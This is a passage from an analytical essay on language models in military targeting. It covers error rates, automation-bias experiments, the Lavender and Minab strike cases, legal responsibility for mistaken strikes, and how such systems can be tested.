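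The Maritime Executive writes that recent frontier models are less likely than older chatbots to make things up but can still err. That is plausible, but the magazine gives no measurement, so its claim is not enough to estimate how often the models that American staff use today make errors, especially when Hegseth's 30-day rule keeps changing which models those are.

Even a current average would hide the difference between easy and hard cases. Suppose a model is wrong on 2 per cent of routine questions and 40 per cent of unusual ones. On a benchmark where 95 per cent of the questions are routine, its average error rate would be 3.9 per cent. In a war, where perhaps half the questions are unusual, it would be wrong 21 per cent of the time. In *Is AI already killing people by accident?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, suggests that AI might help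 with logistics while making more errors in targeting, and that it may do worse in unfamiliar situations. He gives no data, and wants the military to study the effects directly.

An average error rate also gives every error the same weight, so a misspelt street name counts as much as an invented weapons shipment. It does not show whether errors are independent, either. Ten reports that repeat the same mistake about a building can seem to corroborate each other, which is a more serious problem than ten mistakes on unrelated subjects.

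Even a very accurate model can raise mostly false alarms when threats are rare. Suppose a model screens 10,000 cargoes, one of which contains nuclear components. It always recognises the real case and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless cargoes. It will raise about 11 alarms, of which 10 are false, even though it classifies 99.9 per cent of the cargoes correctly.

Commanders hear about the alarms but not about the thousands of harmless cargoes the model classified correctly. Over 90 per cent of the reports that reach them can therefore be wrong, even though the model's overall error rate is 0.1 per cent. An officer who trusted an alarm because the model is almost always right would be relying on the overall error rate, when the relevant figure is the error rate among alarms.

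## Whether a person who approves the output still judges it

Officials defend military AI largely by saying that an officer can still reject a mistaken output, such as a false alarm about a cargo. This defence works only if the officer forms a judgement of the case that could differ from the output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

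Accepting a wrong output or rejecting a correct one can kill people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at CSET, argues that having a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, because adding a person does not automatically reduce the risk. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), she gives the example of US Navy pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 because manual corrections make a crash more likely. But a launch is a narrow task that engineers can test repeatedly. A language model that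 nominates buildings for attack has no comparable test record, so the officer who approves the nomination has to catch some of its errors.

### How judgement weakens

The simplest problem is too little time. An officer who has thirty seconds for a twelve-page file cannot read it, however skilled or sceptical they are.

Another officer might have a whole afternoon to review the model's summary but nothing else to read. That officer can judge whether the summary is plausible, but needs independent information, such as the original reports or a new photograph, to check whether it is true.

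Habitual trust develops more slowly. After 200 correct recommendations, an officer can reasonably expect the next one to be correct and may stop opening the files. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers could therefore be less likely to catch the errors that a more accurate model still makes.

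Organisations can form the same habit. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The established practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

Officers may also lose skills that they no longer use. For example, an analyst who has edited a model's assessments for two years may find it hard to write one from scratch. Such deskilling is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of it in the military. The closest experimental evidence comes from outside the military. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified items with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took the AI away, and their error rate did not fall as they continued alone. They also applied the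 bias to ambiguous items. However, they had learned the AI's errors during a short experiment, which is different from losing an old skill over several years.

More time helps an officer judge the output only if the officer has sources to check it against, such as the original reports, and still opens them.

### What a ranked list settles in advance

Suppose a staff asks a model to choose ten targets from forty sites and rank them. The approving officer has an hour, an average of six minutes per target, but people tend to spend longer on items at the top of a list. The officer spends no time on the thirty sites the model left out, even if one of them is more important than anything on the list. The officer was supposed to decide which of the forty sites mattered most, but is now reviewing the model's choices.

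The wording of the output narrows the officer's choice further. "Command post with twelve fighters" and "office building where one source reported twelve fighters last week" could describe the same place. An officer who reads the first description has less reason to ask about the source or about who else works there.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that ranking, framing and narrowing of this kind constrain independent judgement even though the human keeps formal authority to decide. They expect people to question a system less as it proves fast and consistent. They offer an argument rather than data, but a war game at the US Army War College produced a good example.

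*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 game about operations in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution and got a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players took thirty minutes to realise this, and even then one of them deferred to the tool, saying "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

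This is anchoring, in which a first suggestion limits what people consider afterwards. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and one game cannot show how often anchoring happens or whether a plan from a confident colleague would have had the same effect.

In another exercise that month, Army strategists on a basic course had to propose a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the tool's first recommendation, so they did not simply accept it. But neither the students nor the tool mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have addressed. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot raise a subject that nobody has mentioned. That goes beyond the evidence, since the students missed Taiwan too. The exercise does suggest that people can reject a recommendation as too aggressive and still not notice that it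 leaves something out.

American policy does not clearly cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. According to IAPS, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not extend to it. Annett and Giordano read the directive more broadly, as requiring human involvement whenever forces use AI in operations. Even on their reading, a person who approves the first item on a list would meet the requirement.

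### When people cannot check the advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment presented as a drone mission, in which participants were reminded that errors could kill children. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

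After participants answered, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, but not that its advice was random.

The first experiment had 135 participants. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was 72.1 per cent before the robot gave its answer and 53.8 per cent, little better than chance, after it disagreed. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, the reversal rate was 67.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. A version of the robot that answered in a plain text box was nearly as persuasive as one with a human-like body and expressions.

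Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. People who stuck to their answers had also been more confident in them from the start. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed their answers.

The participants were not military personnel, and Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real targeting procedures. Participants also had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's advice. The experiments are therefore good evidence of what people do when they are unsure and have no independent information, but weaker evidence about an analyst who can open the original file. Participants could look at the picture for as long as they wanted before giving their first answer, which suggests that time to think may not be enough.

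Horowitz and Kahn used a task that participants could check more easily. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft.

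In most rounds, participants then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random. Participants could keep their answer or switch.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for people who knew a little more and 16 per cent for those with the strongest background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The differences are fairly small, and switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was correct.

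### Trained users who resisted bad advice

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

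The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials that the researchers counted, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent, but the advice was correct in many of those trials. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Cadets and the other group both failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of the counted trials. The researchers classify this as algorithm aversion, but acknowledge that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

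The results are encouraging, but they do not establish that military training made the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent when practising compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. They also took the survey three years after the civilians, when ChatGPT had made AI much more familiar. And because the cadets were students identifying a picture, the results may not hold for officers with a queue of targets to approve.

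*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a replica of a military AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. According to a reader's summary on Schneier's site, participants who were more vengeful towards the adversary were also more likely to approve strikes. Vengefulness could affect a person's decision on any target list, whether or not AI produced it.

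These participants knew that nobody would die if they approved a strike. They may also have behaved differently because researchers were studying them. An officer in the third month of a war may be tired and under orders to find more targets, conditions that are hard to reproduce in an experiment.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of how people respond to a robot's advice on ethical decisions in military settings, provides two smaller pieces of evidence that support the same conclusion. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and none said they had followed the robot's advice blindly. But few people would describe their own decision as blind obedience, so what they wrote is weaker evidence than what participants did in the other experiments.

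In an Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battles, with and without software that labelled objects on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes where people trusted their own eyes. This fits Holbrook and colleagues' finding that confident people were more likely to stick to their answers.

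Taken together, the experiments suggest that people resist a machine's bad advice better when they know the task and can see the evidence for themselves. They do not support the claim that people always approve what a machine recommends. But language models often do work where the approving officer has neither advantage, such as summarising hundreds of reports that the officer will never read.

The experiments may also make people look more independent than they would be at work. Holbrook and colleagues, Horowitz and Kahn, and the West Point researchers all asked participants for their own answer before showing them the advice. They therefore measured whether advice could change a judgement people had already made, whereas an officer reviewing a target list usually sees the recommendation before forming one.

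Of these experiments, only the War College games are known to have used a language model. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that conversation, complex written answers and the wide range of tasks make reliance on such models harder to measure.

### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claims about hurried approval concern Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers about the war in Gaza, reported that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected members of armed groups. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They also said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

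The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Researchers disagree about whether approvals took only 20 seconds. *Black Box Warfare* repeats the reports that they did, in a passage quoted on Schneier's site, and gives a total of more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a Washington Post investigation and write that the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, Lavender's use reflected how much confidence commanders required before accepting a target. If so, the main problem was the threshold rather than the person approving the names, because a lower threshold puts more wrong names on the list however long the review takes.

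If officers did review 37,000 names at 20 seconds each, the reviews would have taken about 206 hours in total, compared with more than 6,100 hours at ten minutes each. But more time would not have helped much if the officers only checked whether the target was male, because a man whom the system has wrongly marked as a militant passes that check.

Published accounts describe Lavender as software that scores people using surveillance data. This does not require a language model, and Lavender is not known to be one. The case is therefore relevant to how people approve a machine's nominations, but it provides little evidence of how often a language model's nominations are wrong.

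### How shorter reviews can outweigh a better model

An invented example illustrates how much the length of a review can matter. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 50 of them (5 per cent) are wrong. Officers who spend ten minutes on each nomination catch 80 per cent of the errors, while those who spend one minute catch 20 per cent. A better model then halves the error rate to 2.5 per cent, but the headquarters uses it to produce 5,000 nominations, of which 125 are wrong.

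| | Ten-minute reviews | One-minute reviews | Better model, one-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong before review | 50 | 50 | 125 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Errors left | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Hours of review | 167 | 17 | 83 |

With one-minute reviews, the better model cuts remaining errors from 4 per cent of nominations to 2 per cent, so the headquarters could truthfully announce that it had halved its error rate. But it now handles five times as many targets, so the number of remaining errors rises from 40 to 100. Both the rate and the total are higher than with the original ten-minute reviews.

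Ten-minute reviews of all 5,000 nominations would leave 25 errors and take about 833 hours, roughly a week's full-time work for a team of 20. US forces struck 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, so a commander working at a similar pace would need a much larger team or shorter reviews.

The table leaves out good nominations that officers reject. If reviewers of the 5,000 nominations wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the correct ones, they would turn down 244 good targets while catching 25 bad ones, so most rejections would be mistakes. A commander who noticed this might press the reviewers to approve more, even though only their rejections prevented the 25 bad strikes.

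These catch rates are made up. The real ones would depend on the targets, the evidence and the reviewers, and militaries have not published them. Total errors would not rise if one-minute reviews caught at least 68 per cent of the better model's errors (instead of 20 per cent), which would leave no more than 40.

### Why a second check may add little

A headquarters could add a second reviewer to catch the ten errors that remain after the ten-minute reviews of 1,000 nominations. If the second reviewer works from separate evidence and catches 80 per cent of them, two remain. But if the first reviewer missed all ten because a database wrongly listed ten buildings as barracks, a second reviewer who consults the same database will pass them too. A commander may then trust the file more because two people have signed it.

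Asking the model to check its own answer has the same weakness. The model may catch an arithmetic error or a sentence that contradicts a report. But if the report is out of date, the model will probably confirm its first answer, because that answer matches the report. A model from another company might make different reading mistakes, but it cannot correct an old record that both models treat as current. In the case of the Chinese ship, the second use of AI did not check the conclusion.

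The same problem can continue after a strike. Annett and Giordano warn of a feedback loop in which a military judges the results of its decisions through the same data systems that informed them. If software mislabels a clinic as a command post and the assessment after the strike uses that label, the military may record the destruction of a command post. Nobody would learn of the error unless someone compared the record with a source outside the system, such as a witness or a hospital.

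### Testing the remedies

Training has the most support, although no study here compared officers before and after a course. The West Point results suggest that people who know both the task and the technology resist bad advice better. But Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little AI background switched more often than those with almost none. A one-hour introduction to a chatbot could therefore leave users feeling competent without knowing where it fails. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that staff deliberately break models in training to see the failures for themselves. They also want planners to think about a problem before consulting the AI, and to stop using it if they no longer understand their own plan.

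Trained users still depend on what others tell them about a system. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent otherwise. Relying on such a description is sensible if it is true, but if officials call a new model well tested after a few weeks of trials, officers could trust it too much.

Making officers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation could reduce anchoring. Holbrook and colleagues cite research in which making people think harder reduced overreliance on AI, though the task was planning healthy meals. Their own participants committed to an answer first, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. Recording a judgement first is therefore unlikely to be enough unless officers also have evidence that did not come through the model. Collecting that evidence takes time,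 which offsets some of the speed the software was meant to provide.

Showing users the sources is promising, but the evidence is harder to interpret. *Black Box Warfare* found that adding explanations reduced aversion to the AI and led to more thoughtful evaluation, according to its abstract. The reader's summary on Schneier's site describes these explanations as three pieces of source data for each strike. Less aversion is an improvement only when the recommendation is right, and the abstract does not report whether participants became better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research that favours designs which push users to verify an answer independently, and they warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A link to an original report is therefore safer than the model's own justification, provided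 that the officer has time to open the report.

A commander could protect that time by capping the tempo, for example by limiting each reviewer to six nominations an hour and slowing the software's output when the queue grows. None of these experiments tested such a cap. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched more often in harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and more obscured pictures, so they don't show how much haste alone mattered. Holbrook and colleagues' results suggest that a slower pace will do little for officers who have no other evidence. The delay would be a bigger problem when the target is a rocket launcher that is about to move than when it is a building that analysts have watched for months.

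A military could test whether any of these measures work by planting nominations it knows to be wrong. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. A headquarters could run the test in exercises, where a missed error cannot lead to a strike, and compare reviewers given ten minutes with reviewers given one. The responsible AI officers whom Probasco and colleagues propose could record the results. The headquarters would have to repeat the test whenever a new model arrived, because reviewers would have learned to spot the old model's mistakes.

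## Who answers for an error

A headquarters can plant errors to find out how many mistakes its reviewers miss. Who must answer for a real strike on the wrong building depends on what each person involved knew and could have changed. The strike on the girls' school in Minab on 28 February is a good test case because officials have described most of its stages to journalists. It is also a reason not to blame AI too quickly, since the earliest known mistake was an out-of-date database entry.

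### What went wrong at Minab

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016 it had its own fence, three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an early legal analysis of the strike. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied target data to Central Command, still listed it as part of the base.

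The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's internal investigation, based on unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. They said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first day had cut the time for finalising targets. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old label, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Two Tomahawk missiles then killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

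An analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. That imagery would date from about 2019, yet commercial pictures from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Either the officials had poorer pictures or nobody recognised what was in them.

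CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed the warnings, which The New Arab described as alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. A later CNN story in Egypt Independent said they did so for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets.

These accounts agree that old data was the direct cause. But in September a UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both could be true, though different analysts might be responsible for a mistake about a person's whereabouts and a mistake about a building.

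The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the findings until at least after the 3 November elections. Most of the detail therefore comes from anonymous sources whose evidence is still secret.

### What is known about AI's part

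In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from a common human error rather than new technology. The newspaper also reported that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

By September, officials involved in the investigation were saying that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. The staff had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

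The March and September accounts can both be right. People left the wrong label in the database for years, and staff may then have questioned it less because it appeared in Maven. Just Security similarly argues that software could repeat an old mistake and make it look like fresh analysis.

The claim that staff wrongly expected Maven to warn them is harder to reconcile with CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings. In Egypt Independent's version, the warnings were in databases, so they may never have appeared on the Maven screen. But if commanders saw the warnings and went ahead, too much trust in software is a poor explanation, because they were overruling it.

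The published accounts do not establish that a language model summarised or ranked the Minab file. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that they also do not establish that any AI system independently decided to attack. NDTV's headline goes further than the evidence by putting an AI kill chain "behind" the strike.

### From the software company to the state

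The developer of a language model usually knows the least about a particular strike. Anthropic knew that Claude could make mistakes, but a company whose model runs on a classified network would not normally see the target files. The developer would bear more responsibility if it had overstated the model's reliability.

Palantir, which built the platform around the model, was in a better position to know what Maven checked. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. An unnamed person said the function had already caught some anomalies. Palantir could probably have built it earlier, though there is no public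 evidence that the Pentagon asked for it.

Someone also has to choose which data the platform uses. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms can flag old data and prompt users to obtain newer images, so if staff did feed the system outdated data, this was a preventable failure to configure the platform properly. The person who configured the platform may never have seen the Minab file.

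The DIA could have connected the two record systems or made old entries expire. According to The Decoder, it oversees both the main database and its delayed replacement. It did not directly address their flaws when Bloomberg asked.

The analyst who noticed the changes had the right information but may have had no way to remove the target. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedures let analysts report concerns about a target, and how staff review the target afterwards. If no such procedures existed, the analyst may have done all that the job allowed.

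Targeting officers and military lawyers at Central Command could have objected to the target. Just Security says they shared the duty to verify it, but notes that a lawyer who reviewed a file with the wrong label would not have found the mistake. If CNN's sources are right, the senior commanders are harder to excuse, because they had a warning and the authority to wait.

Hegseth also removed people who might have helped. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme had called for staff to map where civilians were before an attack, until the administration ended it in 2025. Officials told Bloomberg that the cuts reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. It is unclear whether such a review would have caught the error.

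### What the law of armed conflict requires

Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. If they are unsure whether a school has a military use, they must presume it is civilian. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target and limit harm to civilians. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that sets out these rules in detail, but Just Security treats the main ones as customary law that binds the country anyway.

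A failure to verify can undermine the other two rules. An officer who mistakes a full school for an empty barracks will expect few civilian deaths, so the attack will look proportionate.

How much checking is feasible depends on the time and staff available. If comparing a fixed site with a recent satellite picture takes ten minutes, 20 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. That may be too slow for a rocket launcher that has just appeared, but the Minab compound had been in the database for years. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

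The duty to take precautions also continues after the first missile. Just Security reports that there were three missiles, while Bloomberg's sources say there were two. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second missile then hit. Investigators would need to find out whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles or could have stopped the later ones.

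Lawyers judge commanders by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In the 2003 Galić case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of that information. A commander who ignores a readily available warning has not made reasonable use of the available information.

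A commander can meet this standard without understanding how every tool works. Few commanders could explain how a radar filters its signals, but they can know from tests how often it misidentifies an aircraft. When nobody can explain a language model's recommendation, a commander needs similar grounds for relying on it, such as tests on the same kind of target. Evidence that did not come through the model would also help. Without either, the commander cannot tell whether there is doubt about the building, and so cannot properly apply the presumption that protects schools. Relying on the recommendation would then be unreasonable even if the building turned out to be a barracks.

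A violation of these rules is not always a crime. Just Security argues that this kind of war crime requires intent and knowledge under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, so an honest error based on an old database would not qualify. The UN mission concluded that US forces had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly, and it called the attack a war crime. Its report is not binding, but Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that it could eventually support cases in international courts.

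They disagree about both the law and the facts. Just Security would not accept recklessness as enough. It wrote before CNN reported the bypassed warnings, and it left open a different conclusion if someone had specifically warned commanders about the school. An alert that much of the data on Iran was old is less specific than a warning about this building, so investigators need the exact wording.

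Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member knew, or should have known, of a duty and neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. The charge applies only to service members, so prosecutors could not bring it against Hegseth or the engineers who built Maven.

### The responsibility gap

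Even a careful inquiry might find nobody who can fairly be blamed. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people answer for a machine because they can control or predict what it does. A machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. Matthias concluded that nobody can fairly bear responsibility for the harm if nobody had enough control over the machine.

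Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied this argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that fighting a war justly requires someone to bear responsibility for the deaths. Programmers could not foresee every choice made by a weapon designed to choose for itself, and they might have warned the military of this. The commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

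Sparrow's argument applies less well to a language model that advises a staff. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another, and want critics to specify whether a system advises, recommends or carries out a decision. The weapon Sparrow describes attacks by itself, whereas people approve the targets in Maven. Language models also usually stay fixed between updates instead of learning from each use.

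But a fixed model can still be unpredictable. If its summary of reports on a compound omits the only one that mentions a playground, the developer could not have predicted that particular omission.

One reply is that commanders remain responsible for the means they choose. A commander who relies on an untested model is at fault in the same way as one who relies on an unvetted informant. This reply is convincing when testing was poor or the staff had no time to check, but less so when the model had done well in realistic tests and the officers checked what they could and still missed the omission.

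States also answer for what their armed forces do, whatever tools those forces use. A state can owe an apology and compensation for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime. This gives the victims' families a state to claim against, but it does not settle who deserves blame, and such claims are difficult to enforce against a powerful country.

Duties can also apply earlier, to the people who buy, test and configure a system. They work under less pressure than an officer in a war, and they can refuse a model that leaves out too many important details. But this spreads responsibility widely. If ten officials each made a small and defensible choice, an inquiry might find ten minor faults, none of which seems to match the number of deaths.

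The Minab strike does not look like a true responsibility gap. According to the published accounts, people knew the data was old, and an analyst had recorded changes at the site. Any of several officials could have prevented the strike without understanding how an AI model works.

### The officer who approves the strike

A military can also blame one person too much. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised.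 Much of the public discussion still focused on pilot error.

An officer with one minute to review a target could be in the same position. The officer's signature makes it look as though they controlled the decision, when other people set the pace, chose the data and bought the model.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos describes authorising his platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 to fire at what turned out to be the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He had relied on snipers, a machine-gun team and radio intercepts, and could have questioned his own men directly. An officer who reads a model's summary has less control, because they cannot ask about a report left out of the summary unless they know it exists. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might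 have helped him, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision.

People may also feel less responsible when a machine is involved. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) discusses this as a "moral buffer", mainly in relation to autonomous weapons. An officer could therefore feel less responsible for a strike before it happens but receive most of the blame afterwards.

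Witnesses told Congress at a hearing in Washington on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning does not show how often such failures happen. But if commanders set a pace that leaves no time to authenticate targets, which means confirming that the information about them is genuine and correct, they should answer for the resulting errors along with the officers who approved the targets.

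### What records an inquiry would need

To divide the blame fairly, investigators have to reconstruct what each person saw and did. For a strike that involved a language model, they would need at least these records.

| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The exact request (prompt) and the full answer | Whether the question suggested an answer, and what the model left out |
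| The model's version and settings | Whether anyone had tested that version for the task |
| The sources retrieved and displayed, with their dates | Whether newer evidence existed and whether the reviewer saw it |
| Alerts, and who dismissed them | Who knew that the data might be wrong |
| Time spent on each file, and the length of the queue | Whether the reviewer had a realistic chance to check |
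| The reviewer's changes, objections and refusals | Whether the reviewer questioned the output |

The military would have to save the model's original answer, because repeating the request may produce a different one. It would also need to keep old versions of the model, since under Hegseth's 30-day rule, one that helped plan a strike could be out of use long before an inquiry finishes. Even good logs may show that a file was open for ten minutes when nobody was reading it.

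It is unclear whether any military keeps all these records for language models in targeting. Commercial software often logs who opened a file and when, so some of these records may already exist on classified networks.

The US armed forces have long kept safety investigations of aircraft accidents separate from disciplinary cases, so that crews can speak openly about their mistakes. A similar system for AI could collect reports of near misses, such as the planned boarding of the Chinese ship. The incident programme in this year's defence bill would be a start, but Congress has not yet passed the bill.

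Records are of little use unless leaders order an investigation and publish what it finds. According to Just Security, customary law and the Pentagon's rules require the United States to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. The military completed two stages of its damage assessment within a week of the Minab strike. Months later, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, leaders had still not ordered the third stage, a standard review of the intelligence.

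The same records could help settle whether AI makes targeting safer. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths does not by itself show that AI caused them, because the number of strikes and the kind of war may also have changed. Researchers would need to compare the share of strikes that were mistaken with and without AI, for similar targets and review times.

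## Whether a system without a fixed scope can be assessed

A commander can reasonably rely on a language model that nobody fully understands if evaluators have tested it on the same kind of target. To run that test, evaluators need to know in advance what staff will ask the model to do, which documents it will read and which version they will use. Manufacturers of most military equipment write down the equivalent details, but often nobody does this for a general-purpose model.

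### How engineers assess a system

Engineers start an assessment by listing what a system does, the conditions in which it does it and the inputs it receives. Developers of driverless vehicles call this the operational design domain. For a driverless shuttle bus, the domain might be a few mapped streets, in daylight, on dry roads, at less than 40 kilometres an hour. For snow, the developers only have to show that the bus detects it and stops, not that the bus can drive in it.

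Testers then look for hazards by asking, for each function, what would happen if the system did nothing, did the wrong thing or acted too late. A bus that fails to detect a pedestrian could kill someone, so they spend far more time on pedestrian detection than on the doors. They pick test cases from across the domain, with extra ones near its edges, such as dusk or light rain.

Change control keeps the results valid when the system changes. If the developers replace a camera, they work out which hazards the new one affects and repeat the tests for those hazards. Security assessors follow much the same steps, but assume that somebody is trying to make the system fail.

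A language model with a single job can go through all of this. Suppose a tool condenses pilots' post-strike reports into one paragraph. The reports are up to five pages long and follow a standard format. The tool's hazards include changing "damaged" to "destroyed" and dropping a mention of civilians. Evaluators could run it on a thousand old reports and compare each summary with the original.

### Requests, versions and agents

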